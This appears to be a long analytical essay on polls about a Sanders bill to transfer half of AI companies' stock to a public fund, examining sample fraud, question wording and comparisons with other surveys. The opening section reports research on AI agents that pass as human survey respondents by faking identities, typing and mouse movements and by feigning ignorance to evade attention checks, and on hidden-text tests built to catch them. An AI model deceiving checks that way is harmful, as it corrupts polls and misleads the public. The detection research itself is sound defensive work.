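A newer worry is that some respondents are AI programs. Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one to test whether it could pass as a person, and described it in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025). The program used OpenAI's o4-mini model, with instructions of about 500 words and an invented identity that included an age, income, party and home state. It kept a record of its earlier answers to stay consistent, and it could imitate human reading speeds, mouse movements and typing errors.

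Westwood gave the program 20 standard attention checks 300 times each, with a new identity every time. It made 10 mistakes in 6,000 trials. He also gave it tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the Constitution, and it avoided suspicion by declining 97.7% of the time. Completing a typical survey cost about five cents, so a cheat could make a good profit from a $1.50 reward.

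He then looked at seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents. Those polls were so close that between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. In the Verasight poll, by contrast, 849 people answered the version of the question that found 69% support. Ignoring weights, about 320 of them would have to be fake supporters for support among the real respondents to be only 50%. An attacker could not choose which version of the question each fake respondent saw, and so would need about 640 across the whole sample.

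Westwood showed that a program can pass a survey's checks, but joining a panel and staying in it is harder. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make this objection in *Reply to Westwood*, pointing out that managed panels track their members' accounts and behavior over time. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and two of the five researchers have worked for or advised Prolific, a survey platform. The objection is still a good one. Westwood notes that an attacker would need accounts and an invitation to the survey, and he thinks samples recruited by address are probably immune.

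In *Solving the "existential threat"*, Verasight (2025) says that it already follows all five of Westwood's recommendations for panels, including limits on how many surveys people take and checks on where they log in. It also compares members' details with public records such as voter files. The survey limits make fraud less profitable, but they would do less to deter someone who wanted to influence a poll rather than make money.

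### How many respondents might be fake?

The best direct evidence comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 detection tests on AI programs and on 211 people who took a survey in person, then kept the five that flagged many programs but few people. One test looked for unnatural typing, and another used instructions hidden in transparent text that only a program would read.

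They then ran the survey on seven platforms. Among 105 Verasight respondents, 8.6% failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person. The rate was 6.0% on Prolific and 41% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The difference between Verasight and Prolific could easily be due to chance, because Verasight's figure represents only nine people and its margin of error ranges from roughly 5% to 15%.

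A failed test doesn't prove that a respondent was a program, because real people sometimes paste in text or look up answers. Even so, the result is less favorable than Verasight's (2026) statement that two outside studies found "near zero evidence" of AI programs in its data. The strongest of the five tests would have been little help in the June poll, because it depends on typing and all 17 published questions were multiple choice.

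If 8.6% of the 849 respondents (73) were fake, the 69% support for the transfer could be noticeably wrong in either direction, but a majority of the real respondents would still support it. Real support would be 66% if all the fake respondents supported the transfer, and about 75% if they all opposed it.

More capable programs could be harder to catch. Zhang and colleagues had an expert who knew all of their tests design a program, and the tests never detected it. The program took 22.5 minutes per survey, against 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for every $1 it earned, so it would be useless for petty fraud at those prices.

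Dishonest humans may be a bigger problem than bots. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes networks of people abroad who get into American surveys for the money. Pew Research Center (2026) found that removing bogus respondents reduced error on most measures, but that no method of doing so was reliable. Matching an opt-in sample to voter files made its results slightly worse, mostly because it removed honest people, some of whom had declined to give a name or address. Verasight's phone check avoids that mistake, but people with real phone numbers can still give false answers.

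### Verasight's record in elections

Election results show whether a pollster's samples have the right political balance, and Verasight's election polls have been accurate. In 2025 it collected more than 7,000 responses in Virginia, New Jersey, California and New York City. Across six contests, its estimate of the winner's lead was off by an average of 1.5 points and at most 2.6.

The midterm elections of November 2026 were a harder test, because most polls underestimated the Democrats. In the final weeks, two national polls with Verasight data showed Democrats ahead by 12 and 11 points, while the main polling averages showed a lead of 8.8. Verasight, writing while some states were still counting, put the actual lead in the House vote at 13.2 points.

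Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, blames the industry's error mainly on bad guesses about who would vote. He is not a neutral judge, because he publishes one of the two polls. If he is right, the main source of that error does not apply to the June survey, because Verasight was measuring the views of all adults and did not have to guess who would turn out. Morris also found that people in his polls who said they would definitely vote had favored Kamala Harris over Trump by 5.2 points in 2024, almost the same margin as among the actual 2026 electorate. He acknowledges that this check could miss some kinds of bias, for example if Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats were less willing to take surveys.

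Verasight (2025) also advertises a forecast of the 2024 presidential election that was correct in every state. That is weaker evidence about its polling, because the forecast combined presidential approval ratings with economic data and was not based on how people said they would vote.

The closest thing to a test on a policy question is California's Proposition 50, a ballot measure among the six contests in 2025. Voters there had a whole campaign to make up their minds, while many people in the June survey were probably deciding about the stock transfer on the spot. There will also be no official count to compare their answers with.

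## How much does the 69% depend on the wording of the question?

Different wording would probably have produced less support, because people who decide on the spot rely mostly on the question. Support was 64% rather than 69% when the question named Bernie Sanders, although chance could explain a gap of that size. The lack of an "unsure" option probably mattered more. If the poll had offered one, support might have been closer to half, but supporters would very probably still have outnumbered opponents.

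### The two versions

In one version of the question, Verasight wrote, "Recently, a Senator proposed legislation that would require artificial intelligence companies to transfer 50 ..." It then asked, "Do you support or oppose this proposal?" The other version replaced "a Senator" with "Senator Bernie Sanders" and was otherwise identical.

In this split-sample experiment, chance alone decided who saw Sanders's name, so the two halves should be alike in other ways. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the name must be the cause.

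| Answer | "A Senator" (849 people) | "Senator Bernie Sanders" (841 people) | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly support | 21% | 24% | +3 |
| Somewhat support | 48% | 40% | −8 |
| Somewhat oppose | 20% | 21% | +1 |
| Strongly oppose | 12% | 15% | +3 |
| **Total support** | **69%** | **64%** | **−5** |

The four answers in the first column add up to 101% because of rounding.

### Did Sanders's name make a difference?

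Probably, but the evidence falls just short of the usual standard. The margin of error for a difference between two groups is larger than the margin for either group, because chance affects both. The formula is

margin = 1.96 × √(*D* × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂))

where *p* is the level of support in each half, *n* is the number of people in it, and *D* is the design effect of about 1.38 implied by Verasight's stated margin. The result is 5.3 points. Sanders's name could therefore have cost the proposal as much as 10 points of support, or nothing.

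The gap is about 1.9 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), slightly below the 1.96 researchers usually look for. If the name had no effect, about 6% of such experiments would still show a gap of five points or more. Verasight published whole percentages, so the exact gap could be anywhere from about four points, which would clearly fail the usual test, to about six, which would pass.

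The drop in total support came entirely from the "somewhat support" answer, which fell eight points. Strong support and strong opposition each rose three points, as one might expect when a question names a famous and divisive politician. Taken alone, the eight-point fall is larger than chance would easily produce, but it is the largest of four changes, and singling it out exaggerates the evidence. When all four answers are tested together, chance would produce differences at least this large about 5% of the time, close to the result for total support.

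Naming Sanders seems to have mattered most to Republicans. Verasight reports that 59% of them supported the transfer when "a Senator" proposed it and 48% when Sanders did. If each half of the sample had about 300 Republicans, the margin of error for that difference would be about 9 points, so the 11-point fall is probably real. Republicans were a little over a third of the sample, so their fall would reduce total support by about four points, which leaves very little change among everyone else. Respondents could only support or oppose the proposal, so about 52% of Republicans must have opposed it when Sanders was named, though Verasight's write-up describes the 48% as a sign of potential for bipartisan support.

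The write-up also gives support among Democrats (82%) and independents (77%) for the version without Sanders's name. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 69% total. Support among Republicans was 59%, so about half of the sample would have to be Republicans for the average to be 69%, which is more than most polls of adults find. Perhaps Verasight left people with no party preference out of all three groups, and those people were less supportive. Verasight did not publish the number of people in each group.

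The experiment may slightly understate the effect of Sanders's name. He had been promoting the plan for two and a half weeks, so some people who read "a Senator" presumably knew which one. The 69% is still the better measure of what people think of the idea by itself, but the 64% is closer to what they would think in a real campaign, where everyone would soon learn whose bill it was.

### Support by age

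| Age | "A Senator" | "Senator Bernie Sanders" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 81% | 69% | 75% |
| 30–49 | 69% | 69% | 69% |
| 50–64 | 66% | 61% | about 64% |
| 65 and over | 62% | 57% | about 60% |

A majority of every age group was in favor in both versions, and older people were generally less supportive. The 12-point fall among people under 30 is surprising, since young voters were among Sanders's strongest supporters when he ran for president in 2016 and 2020.

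Luck may explain much of the gap. If about 170 people under 30 saw each version, the margin of error for the difference between the versions is about 11 points, which is only just smaller than the 12-point gap. Even if the name had no effect on anyone, there would be roughly a one in ten chance of a gap at least this unlikely in one or more of the four age groups. The average of the two versions is a safer estimate of support among people under 30, at about 75%. Verasight's write-up gives only the higher figure, 81%.

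Young people's support was also fairly mild. When Verasight left out Sanders's name, 58% of them somewhat supported the transfer and 23% strongly supported it. Strong support was highest among people aged 30 to 49, at 25% without Sanders's name and 30% with it.

### What Verasight left out

Verasight disclosed the most drastic parts of the plan by telling respondents that the law would "require" companies to transfer half of their stock. But it did not mention the tax, the $200 million threshold, the commission, the possible payments to Americans, or the cost to existing owners, who include people saving for retirement. It also did not say that the companies would receive nothing in return, so respondents could have assumed that the fund would buy the shares, which would be a very different law.

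Mentioning the $1,000 a year would probably have raised support, as would mentioning that the tax is limited to large companies, which would reassure people who worry about startups. Mentioning losses in retirement accounts would probably have lowered it. Verasight also gave no arguments for or against the bill, although some pollsters do. The Next Web lists two of the missing objections, that the transfer would violate property rights and that it would discourage investment. Sanders's own arguments were missing too, so the question was short rather than one-sided.

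The word "tax" might not have reduced support much. In early June, Verasight gave about a thousand adults a list of AI policies and asked them to check every one they wanted. A tax on AI companies to fund a dividend for the public was the most popular, according to Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). Only 40% checked it, but the other 60% were not necessarily against it, since people can leave a box empty out of indifference as easily as opposition.

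### Public ownership or nationalization?

The words that helped Sanders most were probably "owned by the American public". Verasight could have described the same fund as belonging to the federal government, or the policy as partial nationalization, and an earlier experiment suggests that such a change can affect support a great deal. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, Gallup asked a random half of 1,013 adults whether they favored the government "temporarily taking over" major banks in danger of failing, and asked the other half about "temporarily nationalizing" them. Gallup's *Americans' Views on Bank Takeovers Appear Fluid* reports that 54% favored taking over the banks and 37% favored nationalizing them, although the two phrases described much the same policy.

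If similar wording lowered support for the AI fund by 17 points, the figure would fall from 69% to 52%. This is only a rough guide, because Gallup asked about a temporary rescue of failing banks, whereas Sanders wants a permanent stake in fast-growing companies.

Recent polls do show that government ownership is unpopular as a general principle. In a July 2026 CNBC poll, 19% supported the Trump administration's practice of taking stakes in American companies, 49% opposed it and 32% were undecided, according to International Business Times' *Trump Administration Is Taking Ownership In Private Companies* (2026). Many Democrats who like the Sanders bill may dislike that practice because they distrust Trump, so the gap between 19% and 69% cannot be attributed entirely to wording.

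Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) allows a cleaner comparison, because the same people answered questions about a particular deal and the principle behind it. In August 2025, 43% favored Trump's deal for the government to receive 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for about $9 billion in grants, and 38% opposed it. Only 23% then agreed that it was appropriate for the government to take "a significant ownership stake in a private company", while 56% disagreed. At least some of them therefore favored the deal without agreeing with the principle. Verasight asked only about a particular proposal, and a question about the principle might have drawn much less support.

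A poll question can make even the term "sovereign wealth fund" sound sinister. In July 2025, a Napolitan News Service poll described foreign sovereign wealth funds as "investment funds controlled by the country's rulers" and asked whether they should be allowed to buy American companies. Thirty percent said yes and 43% said no. A critic could describe Sanders's fund in similar terms, since appointees would run it and no citizen could sell a share of it.

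People who know little about a law are especially sensitive to how a question about it is worded. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* describes several experiments on the USA Patriot Act, an antiterrorism law that most of the public knew little about. Reported opinions varied greatly with the wording of the question and the answers offered. The paper attributes this to uninformed people searching the question for clues. Verasight's question gave respondents two strong clues, AI companies on one side and the American public on the other.

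### No way to answer "unsure"

The stock question also had no "don't know" or neutral answer, and many respondents would probably have chosen one. Verasight included an "unsure" option in three other questions in the same survey, all about whether to trust AI companies or the government on safety. In the two questions about general views, 33% and 35% of respondents chose it. In the other question, 56% did, but that figure is a poor guide to the stock question. It comes from a question about a particular dispute in the news, and the option was worded "I'm not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion", which makes it easy to admit ignorance.

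People give more of these answers on unfamiliar subjects. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) reports that 22% of respondents were unsure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI, compared with only 9% for his handling of the country's 250th anniversary celebrations. The Sanders bill was brand new, and few people have had to think about who should own AI companies.

### Opinions about laws that do not exist

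Some people will give an opinion on almost anything. Around 1980, researchers at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third supported or opposed it. That share fell to about one in ten when the researchers began by offering people the chance to say they had no opinion. Another team got similar results with real but extremely obscure legislation on subjects such as agricultural trade.

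In *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) tested three invented issues in a split-sample experiment, then repeated it. They concluded that people give opinions on such issues largely because of pressure to answer, which comes from how researchers ask the question and how interviewers handle "don't know". Verasight's respondents had no interviewer, but they also weren't offered a "don't know" option.

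Some people still claim in surveys to recognize things that don't exist. A March 2026 survey about technology companies included an invented one called Moros, and some registered voters claimed to have heard of it (Caltech, 2026). Voters aged 18 to 30 were about 3 percentage points more likely to do so than those 65 and over.

Random answers probably don't account for much of the 69%. *Fictitious issues revisited* found that people work out what a question about a fictitious issue probably means and respond to that, rather than answering at random. The Sanders bill is also real, and Verasight told respondents its main provision, whereas nobody could know what the Public Affairs Act would do. Many respondents were probably answering a simpler question, such as whether the public should get a large share of the wealth from AI. Their answers would then be sincere, but would be little evidence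 of whether people want this particular bill.

### How far might support have fallen?

Nobody has tested the same question with an "unsure" option, so any estimate of its effect has to rely on other polls. The table starts from 69% in support and 31% opposed, and assumes that supporters and opponents would have chosen "unsure" at the same rate.

| Share answering "unsure" | Where that share comes from | Support | Oppose |
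|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | The question as Verasight asked it | 69% | 31% |
| 19% | Napolitan News Service, on the Intel deal | 56% | 25% |
| 22% | Puck, on Trump's handling of AI | 54% | 24% |
| 32% | CNBC, on government stakes in companies | 47% | 21% |
| 35% | Verasight, on who should have the final say on AI safety | 45% | 20% |
| 56% | Verasight, on the dispute in the news | 30% | 14% |

Excluding the last row, support would have been between 45% and 56%. It would have fallen below half if at least about 28% of respondents had chosen "unsure", which seems quite likely for such a new proposal. Sanders could not then have cited a majority, but supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by more than two to one.

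Two of Verasight's other polls suggest that the assumption behind the table is reasonable. In the April survey of registered voters, where everyone who answered took a side, 48% said the benefits of AI outweigh the harms. In May, Verasight asked 1,000 adults whether they agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, and let them answer "neither agree nor disagree". According to Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 35% agreed, 37% disagreed and 27% chose neither. Among those who took a side, about 49% agreed, almost the same as in April. The middle option seems to have drawn people from both sides about equally, though the two polls covered different populations and used slightly different wording.

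The assumption could still be wrong for the stock question. Most supporters of the transfer supported it only "somewhat", and they may have been less certain than its opponents. But even if a third of all respondents had chosen "unsure", and all of them had come from the supporters, support would still have been 36%, against 31% opposed.

### The questions that came first

Respondents answered 14 questions, several about AI's dangers, before the one about stock. By then, many had spent several minutes thinking about what could go wrong with AI and had already said yes three times to restricting AI companies.

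The question just before the one about stock may have mattered most. It asked whether various people and institutions, including AI companies, had made respondents' own finances better or worse. Most said AI companies had made no difference, but about twice as many said "worse" as "better". A proposal to take half of the companies' stock for the public could easily have looked like compensation.

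Some of the earlier questions, however, were about AI's benefits, and these might have made some respondents more protective of the companies.

A pollster can measure these effects by changing the order for a random half of the sample. The Economist/YouGov (2026) did so in a poll that began on June 19. About half of the respondents judged the individual terms of an agreement with Iran before giving their overall view, and the rest did the reverse. Verasight's results page shows no similar test. Verasight's experiment with Sanders's name does not measure these effects, because both halves of the sample had answered the same earlier questions. Any effect of the order or the forced choice would have changed both the 69% and the 64%.

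### Do weak preferences count?

Verasight can reply that forced choice is a standard method. When Gallup asked about aid to banks in 2009, 39% were in favor, 59% were opposed, and only 2% gave no answer, though probably far fewer than 98% of Americans had a settled view on bank aid. An "unsure" option gives people an easy way to avoid thinking about the question. Some who choose it do lean one way, and the pollster doesn't learn which.

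Mild preferences also matter, because voters often decide on ballot measures they have barely read about, and their votes count as much as anyone else's. Someone who "somewhat supports" the transfer after ten seconds of thought has still revealed something about their instincts, which politicians have good reason to care about.

Instincts of this kind can change once a campaign begins. In the Verasight survey, 21% of respondents strongly supported the stock transfer and 48% somewhat supported it. Respondents were willing to give strong answers on other subjects. In the same survey, 55% strongly supported making AI companies publish safety test results, according to Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Gallup concluded from its 2009 experiment that either side could win the argument over bank takeovers, depending on how it described them. Opponents of the Sanders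 bill would have a similar opportunity, because most of the transfer's supporters only somewhat support it.

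## What do other surveys find about sharing AI wealth?

Other surveys also find that most Americans want the public to share in the wealth from AI. But people tend to prefer job training, help for displaced workers or cash from a tax on AI companies over public ownership. Support for a government-owned fund is much lower in a poll that let people answer "not sure". The pollsters described the idea in very different ways, so their results are more useful for comparing public ownership with other policies than for checking Verasight's 69%.

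### Testing 79 policies

The largest of these surveys comes from the Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), a group that develops economic policies to address disruption from AI. CSAIP and the polling firm Blue Rose Research surveyed 56,000 Americans about 79 economic policies, according to CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (August 28, 2026). The policies included a US sovereign wealth fund, taxes on AI, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and have to take a lower-paying one.

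Respondents read very short arguments for and against a policy, then had to support or oppose it. CSAIP reports the result as net support, the percentage in favor minus the percentage against. If 60% support a policy and 40% oppose it, net support is +20. Nobody could answer "unsure", so net support is easy to convert back:

support = 50 + (net support ÷ 2)

Net support of +40 therefore means 70% were in favor. On this scale, Verasight's 69% support for the stock transfer would be +38, and its 64% support when Sanders's name was attached would be +28.

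After reading the arguments, majorities supported 61 of the 79 policies. The top dozen all had net support of at least +40, and 48 policies had at least +15. Verasight's two results would rank below the top dozen but above the 31 policies that did not reach +15. This comparison probably overstates the Sanders bill's relative support, because Verasight's respondents had not read an argument against it right before answering.

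CSAIP found significantly more support for policies on jobs and training than for the other three groups it tested, which were taxes, income support, and ownership and governance. It reports strong support for retraining, for compensating workers who lose out to automation, and for strengthening the existing safety net. It describes tax and ownership policies as the least familiar ways to deal with AI's economic effects.

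CSAIP discusses ownership policies as a group, and a wealth fund could be popular even if the group as a whole is not. The Sanders bill would also move resources from corporations to the public and hold AI companies responsible for the disruption they cause, both of which CSAIP found to be popular. Those features may help the bill as much as its unfamiliar mechanism hurts it.

Policies that mention AI did worse than the rest. Of the 48 that do, 31 had majority support, compared with 30 of the other 31 if CSAIP counted majorities the same way throughout. Mentioning AI may not be the reason, because CSAIP included the general policies as benchmarks, and many of them were probably familiar ideas that people already liked.

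Small differences between policies mean little, even with 56,000 respondents. If each person judged only one policy, about 700 people judged each. The margin of error for support would be nearly 4 points before weighting. The margin for net support would be twice as large, because each person who switches sides adds to one total and subtracts from the other. Both margins would be smaller if each person judged several policies.

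### How hard a test are the arguments?

Because CSAIP's survey included arguments, it is a better guide to a real campaign than a question without any. CSAIP describes the case against the policies as "strong" in one passage and as "basic opposition" in another. "Basic" is closer, since the case was a single sentence. In a real campaign, opponents of the Sanders bill could repeat their objections for months, and politicians whom voters trust could make the same case.

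Respondents also read an argument in favor, which could cancel out the effect of the argument against. CSAIP's post reports net support only after respondents had read both, so it does not show how much the opposing arguments reduced support. A policy that ended at +20 might have started at +40 or at +20. CSAIP calls the result an initial reading and says more testing is needed to find out which arguments work.

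Individual questions may also have problems. One reader of the post objected that the item "Guaranteed Health Coverage (Public Option)" combined two policies. A public option is usually a government insurance plan that people can choose to buy, which is not the same as guaranteeing everyone coverage.

### ITIF's criticism of Blue Rose

Five months before CSAIP published its results, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favors faster adoption of new technology, attacked an earlier Blue Rose survey on AI and the cost of living. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) calls that survey "a Democratic Party messaging document" and accuses Blue Rose of asking leading questions.

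ITIF's best example is a question that asked respondents to choose between help for American workers, even if it limited technology companies' profits, and incentives for the companies, even if they profited while eliminating jobs. Nearly 60% chose the workers, according to Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*. ITIF objects that the question implies one side can gain only at the other's expense. The criticism is fair, because someone who expects AI to benefit both had no good answer.

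Blue Rose Research (2026) also asked 6,265 people on December 8 and 9, 2025, to choose between two opposing statements. Of these respondents, 64% chose the statement that the American economy is rigged for the elite, 26% chose the statement that things are mostly fair and people who work hard can get ahead, and 10% were not sure. ITIF says that Blue Rose presented the first statement as an established fact and then treated agreement as confirmation. This criticism is less convincing, because respondents could choose the opposing statement.

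ITIF's most serious charge is about the end of the survey, where Blue Rose showed people a script for a political ad. According to the script, AI would eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says this figure has no credible basis, and that Blue Rose was measuring how well a false claim moved voters toward Democrats.

Most of these objections do not apply to the later survey. CSAIP asked respondents whether they supported or opposed policies, instead of asking them to choose between workers and companies, and showed them arguments on both sides. ITIF had also complained that Blue Rose led with the 69% who thought a superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and gave little prominence to an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%). CSAIP released results for all 79 policies, which makes it harder to emphasize only the convenient ones.

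The charge of partisanship is harder to dismiss. David Shor, the pollster behind Blue Rose, helped launch CSAIP with a veteran of the Obama and Biden administrations and a political strategist, according to *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity*. The founders hope to find policies with broad public support and then lobby Congress to adopt them. This gives them an interest in finding that such policies are popular, and they or their pollster could favor a policy by giving it a weak opponent. They have less obvious reason to favor retraining over a wealth fund, so the ranking of the policies is probably more trustworthy than the high overall level of support.

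ITIF might even welcome that order. It argues that governments do a poor job of helping people who lose work to technology, and that the poll should have focused on this problem. Policies to help such workers did best in CSAIP's survey.

### Ownership or a tax?

Just Capital, a nonprofit that surveys Americans about how companies should behave, asked whether and how the public should share in AI wealth. Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth* reports that 65% thought everyone should get a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate. Among people aged 25 to 44, support was between 78% and 80%.

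The 65% is close to Verasight's result, but agreeing that everyone should benefit is much easier than agreeing to take half of a company. When Just Capital asked about methods, almost every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits. Only the youngest group leaned toward public ownership, wealth funds and share transfers, along with spending on retraining and AI safety. Verasight also found the most support for the stock transfer among people under 30, so young adults were the most open to public ownership in both surveys.

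Political independents were far more supportive than Republicans in Verasight's poll but were the least supportive group in Just Capital's, at 57%, behind Republicans (62%) and Democrats (75%). Unlike Verasight's, Just Capital's three figures are consistent with its overall result. But Just Capital's newsletter does not give the sample size, the dates or the exact question, so it is not a reliable guide to small differences.

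Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a more extreme case, in which robots and AI do almost all paid work. It gave the results to Bharat Ramamurti, who was an economic adviser to President Biden. Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that the most popular answer on who should own the machines was every citizen in equal shares, though it fell short of a majority. More people wanted the profits shared equally than wanted equal ownership, which matches Just Capital's finding that people prefer receiving the money to owning the companies.

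In Verasight's early-June checklist of policies, a tax to pay for a dividend also came first, but only just.

| Policy | Share who checked it |
|---|---|
| Tax AI companies and data centers to pay all Americans a dividend | 39.9% |
| Free retraining for all workers | 37.3% |
| Easier access to unemployment benefits | 36.3% |
| Remove tax breaks for data centers | 35.9% |
| Tie student loan payments to employment and income | 24.5% |
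| Ban the use of AI | 17.7% |
| Do nothing | 8.7% |

The dividend's lead over retraining is less than three points, which could easily be due to chance. More than twice as many people chose the dividend as chose a ban on AI, so the demand for a share of the money cannot come mainly from people who want to stop the technology. The list of options did not include a public stake in the companies, and Verasight did not weight this sample by party or past vote, as it did with its sample two weeks later.

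Verasight ran this survey from June 3 to 8, before Sanders had introduced his bill, but published the figures on July 13, after the stock result. The 40% is therefore not evidence that support fell after the stock poll. Verasight does not appear to have asked the stock question again since June.

### What should the money pay for?

Most voters support taxing AI companies, but the level of support depends on what the tax pays for. In July 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, found that 74% of voters supported a tax on AI companies to train displaced workers, and the same share supported one to create jobs. 70% supported one to expand unemployment insurance, and 59% supported one to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

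The tax would fall on AI companies in every case, so the 15-point gap between training and a basic income must come mainly from how people feel about the spending. Sanders's $1,000 a year is far too little to live on, but like a basic income, it would pay rich and poor the same amount. Sanders might win more support by emphasizing the services his fund could also pay for.

Workers seem to share this preference. In a May 2026 Harris poll for the Milken Institute, they wanted help getting through the transition, "not a check to sit it out", as Fortune (2026) put it. They supported wage insurance, among other policies. Only 27% of workers expected to be better off in five years, compared with 68% of business leaders.

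That seems to conflict with Just Capital's finding that cash is the most popular way to share AI wealth. But people may reasonably want a dividend and still refuse a check "to sit it out", because the check replaces a job, while a dividend is extra money for people who still have one.

People also put workers first when asked about companies rather than the government. In Just Capital's *Mid-Year 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026), the public, investors and corporate leaders ranked uses for the extra profits that companies make from AI. The table shows the percentage of each group who ranked each use in their top three.

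| Use of the profits | Public | Investors | Corporate leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinvest in the workforce | 63% | 67% | not stated |
| Lower prices for customers | 57% | 46% | 40% |
| Research and development | not stated | 48% | 72% |
| Returns to shareholders | not stated | 46% | 54% |

Investors also put workers first, even though they would receive the returns themselves. Corporate leaders disagreed. Among the public, 72% said AI currently benefits shareholders, while only 32% said it benefits workers.

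The Harris Poll surveyed the 1,000 members of the public between April 20 and 27, before Sanders announced his plan. Only people who used AI or had some interest in it could take part, which excluded about a fifth of adults. This helps explain why 70% of respondents expected AI to be good for society within five years, while only 41% in Verasight's survey thought it was already having a positive effect. The people left out would probably be the keenest to take money from AI companies, so Just Capital's sample may understate the demand for sharing. The survey also concerned how companies should spend their profits, and someone who wants companies to spend more on workers does not necessarily want the public to own those companies.

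Protecting workers is also popular with the wider public. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, found that about eight in ten adults think the government should make it a priority. That is a larger share than supported any specific tax or transfer in these polls. A goal like this is easy to support because people don't have to decide who will pay or how.

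### Would people trust a fund?

Americans who want a share of AI wealth may still worry about who would control it. The best evidence on this comes from an international survey by Windfall Trust and the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies how the public can help govern AI. They recruited 1,041 people in 64 countries through Prolific. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* stresses that the survey was not a representative poll. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35, and 98% came across AI at least once a week.

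The participants gave almost opposite answers to two questions about cash. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose direct cash. But when asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people and 9% chose government grants or better public services.

The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but do not trust governments to provide them. Fifty-six percent distrusted their own government to do what is right, and the most common worry about an AI wealth fund was corruption (49%), followed by government interference (32%). Distrust probably explains part of the reversal. But the second question was about a global fund, and people may find it easier to imagine such a fund sending money than running a local hospital.

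These worries matter for the Sanders bill, which would have the president appoint the people in charge. Only 11% of participants wanted governments to choose the members of a council running a global fund, while 34% wanted elections and 48% wanted members chosen mainly for their expertise. The bill does require most of its commissioners to have relevant backgrounds.

The reasons people gave for sharing AI wealth are more favorable to Sanders. The most common, at 46%, was that AI is built on shared human knowledge, which is also his main argument. Another 32% saw sharing as compensation for lost jobs. Only 13% chose the reason that companies should pay people whose personal data they used to train AI without consent.

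The survey also asked participants to choose between two futures in which AI does most tasks. In one, everyone has a guaranteed job with shorter hours, and in the other, everyone has a guaranteed income. Overall, 52% chose jobs and 39% chose income. The gap was smaller in North America, at 47% to 41%. Many who preferred jobs said work gives people purpose and contact with others, which a yearly payment from a fund could not replace.

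### Does support fall when people can say "not sure"?

A February 2025 poll about a wealth fund let respondents say they were not sure. Napolitan News Service (2025) told 1,000 registered voters that a sovereign wealth fund is "an investment fund owned by a government", then asked whether they favored or opposed creating one owned by the federal government. Thirty-six percent were in favor, 37% were opposed and 27% were not sure. Earlier in the survey, only 10% could correctly say what such a fund is.

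The table compares this with other questions about public stakes in companies. The last column leaves out everyone who was unsure, which makes the polls easier to compare with Verasight's.

| Poll | Proposal | Support | Oppose | Unsure | Support among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Half of AI companies' stock to a public fund | 69% | 31% | not offered | 69% |
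| Verasight, June 2026 | The same, naming Sanders | 64% | 36% | not offered | 64% |
| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | 10% of Intel for the government | 43% | 38% | 19% | 53% |
| Napolitan News Service, February 2025 | A federal sovereign wealth fund | 36% | 37% | 27% | 49% |
| CNBC, July 2026 | The Trump administration's stakes in companies | 19% | 49% | 32% | 28% |

Support for public stakes is below half in every poll that offers an "unsure" option. But that option explains only part of the difference from Verasight. Excluding unsure voters raises support for a federal fund from 36% to 49%, which is still 20 points below Verasight's 69%.

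Politics is a likely explanation for the remaining 20 points. President Trump had just signed an order to create a federal wealth fund when the February poll began, so many Democrats may have opposed the fund because it was Trump's. All three lower results concern a policy linked to Trump, while Verasight asked about a plan from the left. Naming the federal government as the owner, instead of the American public, may also have lowered support. People may well prefer taking stock from AI companies to having the government invest in general.

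These opinions could change quickly. Napolitan News Service called its results "very soft" because few voters knew what a wealth fund was. When it asked about Trump's suggestion that the fund might buy TikTok, 41% approved and 46% disapproved. Support was slightly higher than for the general idea, but opposition was also higher, and fewer people were undecided.

The effect of costs is harder to judge. The taxes in the Data for Progress poll would fall on AI companies, and the earlier Blue Rose question mentioned a cost only to technology companies' profits. Most people supported the taxes and chose help for workers, but they had no reason to think they would bear the cost themselves. A pollster could test how much personal costs matter by telling a random half of the sample about losses in retirement accounts before asking about the stock transfer.

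## How strongly do Americans back mandatory safety disclosure?

Nearly nine in ten respondents to the June poll supported mandatory safety disclosure, and more than half of all respondents supported it strongly. But Verasight's question mentioned no drawback and had no "unsure" option. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an AI Policy Institute survey from the week before, included both in its questions on three similar rules and found 59% to 71% support. Mandatory disclosure would therefore probably keep a clear majority in a real campaign, though this is less certain for the stock transfer.

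### The three proposals

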